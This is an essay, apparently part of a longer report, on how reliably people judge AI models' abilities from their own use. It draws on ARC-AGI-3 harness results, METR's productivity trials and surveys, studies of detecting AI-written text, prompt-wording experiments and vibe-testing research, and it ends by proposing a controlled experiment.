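Much the same thing still happens with far stronger models. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it keep notes. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with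 OpenAI's harness. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that Astra couldn't do more than a third of the test.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) objects to a broader version of this mistake, in which researchers take failures on selected puzzles as proof that models lack a whole ability, such as reasoning or understanding other minds. That inference only works if a machine must either have an ability at a human level or lack it entirely.

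Taken too far, though, Gwern's principle would make it impossible to conclude that a model can't do a particular task, since there is always another prompt to try. A researcher can still report how many approaches failed and how much skill and effort went into them. If a manager wants to know whether staff will get good answers from their ordinary prompts, it is useful to learn that those prompts fail. The principle matters most for claims that a model is incapable of something dangerous, because an attacker may try much harder than the tester did.

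### Impressions go out of date

Even a careful judgment may soon be out of date. When ARC Prize launched *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) in March, people could solve all its environments, but frontier models scored under 1%. Astra reached 62.7% on the standard setup in September, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer model scored 100% with a special setup. Someone who tried models on this kind of problem in the spring and found them hopeless would have been badly wrong about them by the autumn.

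Supporters reasonably answer that people should retry tasks that models have failed, as Mollick's impossibility list is meant to encourage. But few people retry everything, and memories of old failures can persist, especially if failures change people's minds more than successes do.

### Which results people hear about

Much of what people believe about models comes from other users' demonstrations, and users rarely share a random sample. Gwern, who is unusually open about this, read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but only about five, or sometimes three, with GPT-3. A reader who sees only the chosen poem can't tell how many were rejected, and so can't judge how often the model writes a good one.

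Mollick had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, and his November 2026 post about it opens with his request to "create the most impressive thing I can share with people". The model made a video, which he says came from that prompt alone. He then had it turn a tiny keyboard into a game console and design a business that would need only twenty minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. The first issues were based on public agendas from 201 local governments.

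Mollick is fairly careful about this. He describes failures, and he says he stopped the business test before finding out whether the model could run the company. The model estimated the chance of success at only 20% to 40%. Even so, a set of tasks that begins with a request for something amazing shows more about what the model can do at its best than about how often it performs that well.

Companies also choose who sees a model first. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not", though he found the model impressive himself. But a commenter in the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* thought critics were even keener to share bad samples than fans were to share good ones. Some of the shared failures came from a setting that makes a model give the same answer every time, so a single wrong answer could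 look like a permanent inability.

Other people can check a user's impressions by repeating the tests, but not everyone can afford to. The day after Mollick's post, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called it a convincing demonstration and urged sceptics to read it. He also said that he couldn't afford to use Fable for more than a few minutes at a time, so he couldn't test any of the examples and was assuming that Mollick was honest. That assumption is reasonable, but the examples an honest writer chooses may still not be typical. Formal testing is also expensive. ARC Prize's standard run of Astra cost $26,000.

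### Quick checks and long use

The programmer Sean Goedecke, in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, distrusts benchmarks because companies have strong reasons to do well on them and because real problems need more context than a test can include. But he doesn't trust quick vibe tests much either. Strong models sometimes fail trick questions for no obvious reason. Pictures stop being informative once they are all fairly good, because it is hard to say whether a picture that puts a pelican's feet correctly on a bicycle's pedals is better than one that adds spokes to the wheels. He thinks people may be able to sense that a model is clever, but could very easily fool themselves.

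He does trust long use on real work. He often gives a coding agent a problem he is already working on and keeps working on it himself. If the agent fails, he has lost little time, and if it succeeds, he may learn something he had missed. Because he has worked on the problem, he can judge the answer on more than its style. The tasks also come from his job, so he isn't picking them to make the model look good or bad.

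GPT-5 is his main example. The mood at its launch was very negative, but three months later he preferred its coding version, GPT-5-Codex, to Claude Sonnet 4.5 because, in his experience, it solved more of the hard problems. He gives no count of successes and failures, so this is still an impression, but it is based on far more relevant evidence than a launch-day test.

Goedecke sees a limit to his method. He is not a strong chess player and would lose to chess programs from the early 1980s. Judging only by his own games, he would think the programs had stopped improving around then, but their ratings have since doubled. A user may likewise notice rapid progress until a model is better than they are at something, and very little after that. In chess, people can still measure progress by having programs play each other and counting the wins, but many kinds of work have no such score.

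Learning what a model can do by using it extensively is also slow. When Goedecke wrote his post, he was still using GPT-5-Codex for most of his work and hadn't decided whether testing either of two newer models was worth the effort.

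## How well users' judgments match measurements

People who trust long experience with AI models disagree with those who distrust it about whether more use makes a person's judgments more accurate and whether good habits can correct the remaining errors. The best-known evidence on the effect of use comes from programmers who estimated how much AI had helped them.

### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

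*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

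In a 2025 study by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. They expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had only read about the study, were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

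The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks took, both with AI and without it. They could tell a long task from a short one but got the direction of AI's effect wrong. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, so a programmer who finished in two hours with AI never found out how long it would have taken without it. Some of them also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the work feel faster.

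It is not clear whether more practice would have helped. Nearly all the programmers had used language models before, but only 44% had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement in speed over the first 30 to 50 hours of using it, which is several times Mollick's ten hours. But the one programmer with more than 50 hours on Cursor worked faster with AI. In a blog post, Willison took this as a sign that the tools have a much steeper learning curve than most people expect.

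Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, replied that earlier studies had found gains among programmers with similar or less experience, so a steep learning curve could not easily explain why this trial didn't. He agreed that some skills may appear only after hundreds of hours, and said the trial could not test that. One fast programmer is too few to settle the matter. The argument is also about speed, and someone could become faster without getting better at judging how much faster.

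METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By then, many programmers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks from the study to avoid the risk of doing them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

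The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) called the data unreliable and said the figures were probably a lower bound on the time saved, because the study missed the people and tasks with the highest expected gains. It thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

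So the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to today's tools. The refusals show that programmers strongly believed AI was helping, but those in the first trial had believed this too, so the refusals don't show that programmers had become better judges.

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked the question. The median answer for speed was higher, at three times. METR had expected a gap between the two, because people may use AI for things that would once have taken a long time but don't matter much, such as an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data.

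People who used AI more reported larger gains, while METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. METR suggested four possible reasons. Its staff knew about the 2025 result and may have lowered their estimates, either closer to the truth or too far. They may also do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI is especially valuable. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation. If that is right, learning about a measured error improved the staff's judgment, which using the tools had not done for the programmers in the trial.

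The survey cannot show whether heavy users gain more or just exaggerate more, because METR did not measure anyone's output. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may be unusual.

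These studies are about how well people judge their own productivity, which is only indirect evidence of how well they judge a model's abilities. A programmer can judge whether a model can fix a particular bug by checking the fix, but has to imagine doing the work without AI to estimate the time saved. Someone could therefore be badly wrong about the time and still know quite well which bugs the model can handle.

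### Skills that seem to grow with use

The best evidence that using AI models can improve people's judgment of them comes from a study of people trying to spot AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, used 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and the other half were model-written counterparts with the same titles and subtitles and similar lengths. Freelancers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence and explained their decision, without being told which answers were right.

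On the first batch of articles, four people who never used language models, or never used them for writing, did little better than chance. They identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. Five people who often used the models for writing identified 93% and mislabeled about 3%. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39. Only the frequent users judged the other four batches, and their majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

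Judging by their explanations, the non-users were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, and thought humans were more likely to write grammatically correct sentences. The frequent users had learned that humans make more grammatical errors and that models overuse particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed that human journalists keep writing "says", while models use variations like "notes" and "explains".

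The sample was only nine people, and nobody assigned them to use the models. The researchers first tested five people, found that one who edited AI text every day was nearly perfect, and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. They may still have been more careful readers before they used the models, since they wrote and edited for a living.

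For one of the five, the skill did not carry over to a newer model. This person had caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but caught only 17% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's newer o1-Pro, and none when o1-Pro was also instructed to make its writing seem more human. The other four still did well, so the group's vote made up for this person's errors. A researcher who relies on a single experienced colleague would not have that protection.

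Frequent users may have done better here than METR's programmers because they had seen the right answers in their own work. Someone who writes with ChatGPT every day knows which text came from the model and can learn what it looks like, but a programmer rarely finds out how long a task would have taken without AI. If this explanation is right, people who use AI extensively learn most about the things they can check as they go.

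Anthropic (2026) also found signs of learning in *Learning curves*, a report on how people used Claude in one week of February. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. They also worked back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a whole task. The gap in success shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kinds of task, and was about 4 points after it also accounted for factors such as the model and the user's country.

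This evidence is much weaker than it first appears, partly because Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. Anthropic also acknowledges that people who got little out of Claude may have stopped using it, which would make the remaining long-term users look skilled, and that early adopters may have been more technical from the start. Even if practice caused the difference, it made people better at getting good answers, not necessarily at predicting when a model will fail.

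### Forecasts of AI progress

If using AI models improves judgment, people who work closely with them might also be better at predicting their progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared different groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons people could have made good forecasts by reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months.

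This ranking fits the idea that familiarity with the models helps, but it does not isolate the effect of using them, because Todd did not sort people by how much they used AI. Experts also read more research and know more people at the companies. Company leaders can see unreleased models. They also have commercial reasons for optimism, which can look like good judgment when progress keeps beating expectations.

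Research experience alone was not enough to forecast AI progress accurately. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

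The mistakes Todd describes in his own forecasts also had little to do with hands-on use. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both errors, which he could have done without using a chatbot.

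### Habits that might correct the errors

METR's 2025 trial shows how people can correct a mistaken impression. The 19% figure came from working times that the programmers reported for each task, so the same people who misjudged AI's overall effect supplied the data used to measure it. They needed only a random way to decide when to use AI and someone to add up the results. An individual could copy this method but would learn slowly, because each programmer did only about 15 tasks, and even all 246 tasks together left a wide confidence interval.

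Users can also test their intuitions about a model by predicting what it will do. In the comments under Buck Shlegeris's post on black-box investigation, William_S suggested choosing a prompt, predicting what percentage of the model's answers would have some property, and then collecting a large number of answers and counting. William_S also suggested predicting which tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, a model could do, or betting on which of two tasks models would master first. Shlegeris thought these exercises were reasonable but perhaps too hard and too high-level for many of the simple behaviours he wanted to understand.

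Writing the prediction down first matters because people who have seen an answer can easily feel they knew it all along. It also lets people measure their calibration. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. Suppose a user gives a model a 90% chance on each of ten tasks and it succeeds at six. The score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33. Lower is better, and the user would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time.

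William_S also recommended software that shows several answers to each prompt, since a single answer may be good or bad by chance. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) showed in *Prompting Science Report 1* that a single question can also be badly misleading. They gave GPT-4o and a smaller version of it 198 questions from GPQA, asking each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question."

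On one question, GPT-4o did 61 percentage points better with one of these wordings than with the other. On another question, it did 63 points worse with that same wording. Across all the questions, the difference was negligible. Someone who had tried both wordings on a single question could easily have concluded, wrongly, that politeness generally helps or hurts.

Asking GPT-4o each question 100 times also showed how inconsistent it was. With the standard prompt, it got about 47% of the questions right more than half the time, but only about 30% right on all 100 tries. Telling it how to format its answer raised the share it got right every time by about 9 percentage points but did not clearly change the share it got right more than half the time, so whether the tip helps depends on how much reliability the user needs.

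Other popular prompting advice did no better. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that threatening a model or offering it a tip had no meaningful overall effect on hard academic benchmarks, though the effect on individual questions again varied unpredictably. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes a test of prompts that tell a model to act like an expert. Across six models and graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, these prompts did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

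All of these tests used difficult academic questions, so the tips may still help with writing or brainstorming, where an expert persona might improve the tone. Still, the tests show that many people can believe something about models and pass it on as practical experience without anyone having checked it properly.

Repeating a prompt shows how reliably one model does one task. To compare models over time, users can keep a fixed set of private tasks and decide what counts as success before running them. The set should include some tasks that current models already do well, which Mollick's impossibility list leaves out. Without them, users will notice when a new model improves but not when a product gets worse, as Claude Code did in spring 2026. A small set involves few tries, so its results still have wide margins of error.

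When two models' answers are close, it helps to compare them blind. Another person or a short script can remove the models' names and shuffle the answers, so that the user doesn't favour the newer or more expensive model. A charming style can still sway the user, and a frequent user may recognise a model from its writing.

Users can record each failure along with the date, the model version, the exact prompt, the tools and the number of tries. With these details, they can repeat the test later and find out whether the failure was due to bad luck, a poor prompt or a weakness that a newer model no longer has. They should record successes in the same way, because a list of failures alone would make any model look bad.

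### Turning a vibe test into a method

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) tried to make informal testing, or "vibe-testing", more systematic. They surveyed 51 people, nearly all of them technical, and found that 82% had vibe-tested models and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also studied 40 public comparisons from sources such as blogs, Reddit and YouTube. They concluded that people personalise both what they ask a model and how they judge its answer.

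They then built an automated version for short programming problems. It takes a description of a user, rewrites benchmark questions to suit that person, and has other language models judge the answers from the user's point of view. If only one answer is correct, it wins. Otherwise, the judges compare qualities such as clarity and fit with the user's work. They see each pair twice, in opposite orders, in case they favour whichever answer comes first.

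Personalising the problems sometimes reversed which model did better. For an imaginary beginner, GPT-5.1 beat a much smaller OpenAI model on 3% of the original problems but on 77% of the personalised ones. When the problems were reworded without being personalised, GPT-5.1 did better on 6%, so new wording alone did not explain the change. For an imaginary advanced programmer, personalising the problems reduced the percentage on which GPT-5.1 did better from 91% to 58%.

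This suggests that two users can disagree about which model is better without either being wrong, because they asked different things and wanted different answers. A report that a model "feels smarter" is therefore of little use to a researcher unless it includes what the person tried and how they judged it. But the four main users were fictional, and the few human checks on the personalised problems were inconclusive. Itzhak and colleagues showed that preferences can depend on the test, but not that a careful vibe test predicts how a model will do on new work.

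### The missing experiment

Neither the Wharton reports nor *From Feelings to Metrics* tested whether people who adopt these habits become better judges of models. An experiment could test both this and the effect of use. Researchers would recruit people with little experience of a particular model and randomly assign them to spend either ten or a hundred hours using it or reading papers and benchmark results about it. The reading groups matter because Mollick's advice is about what people learn from use that they would not learn from reading.

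Everyone would then read descriptions of tasks they had not tried, some from their own field and some from others, and estimate the model's chance of success on each. The researchers would run the model many times on every task to score the estimates, then compare their accuracy with that of a forecast that gives every task the model's average success rate. Users who were no more accurate than that forecast after a hundred hours would have learned little about which tasks the model does well, even if they had become much more productive.

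In each group that used the model, researchers could ask half the people to write down predictions and failures as they worked, to see whether these habits help. A second test a few months later, with a newer model, would show how much of the skill lasts.

METR's follow-up suggests that it would be hard to find people willing to give up AI for such a study. Researchers could instead let everyone keep their usual tools and assign only the extra hours with a model that none of them had used. Paying a group of 100 people for 100 hours each would still cost $500,000 at METR's rate of $50 an hour.
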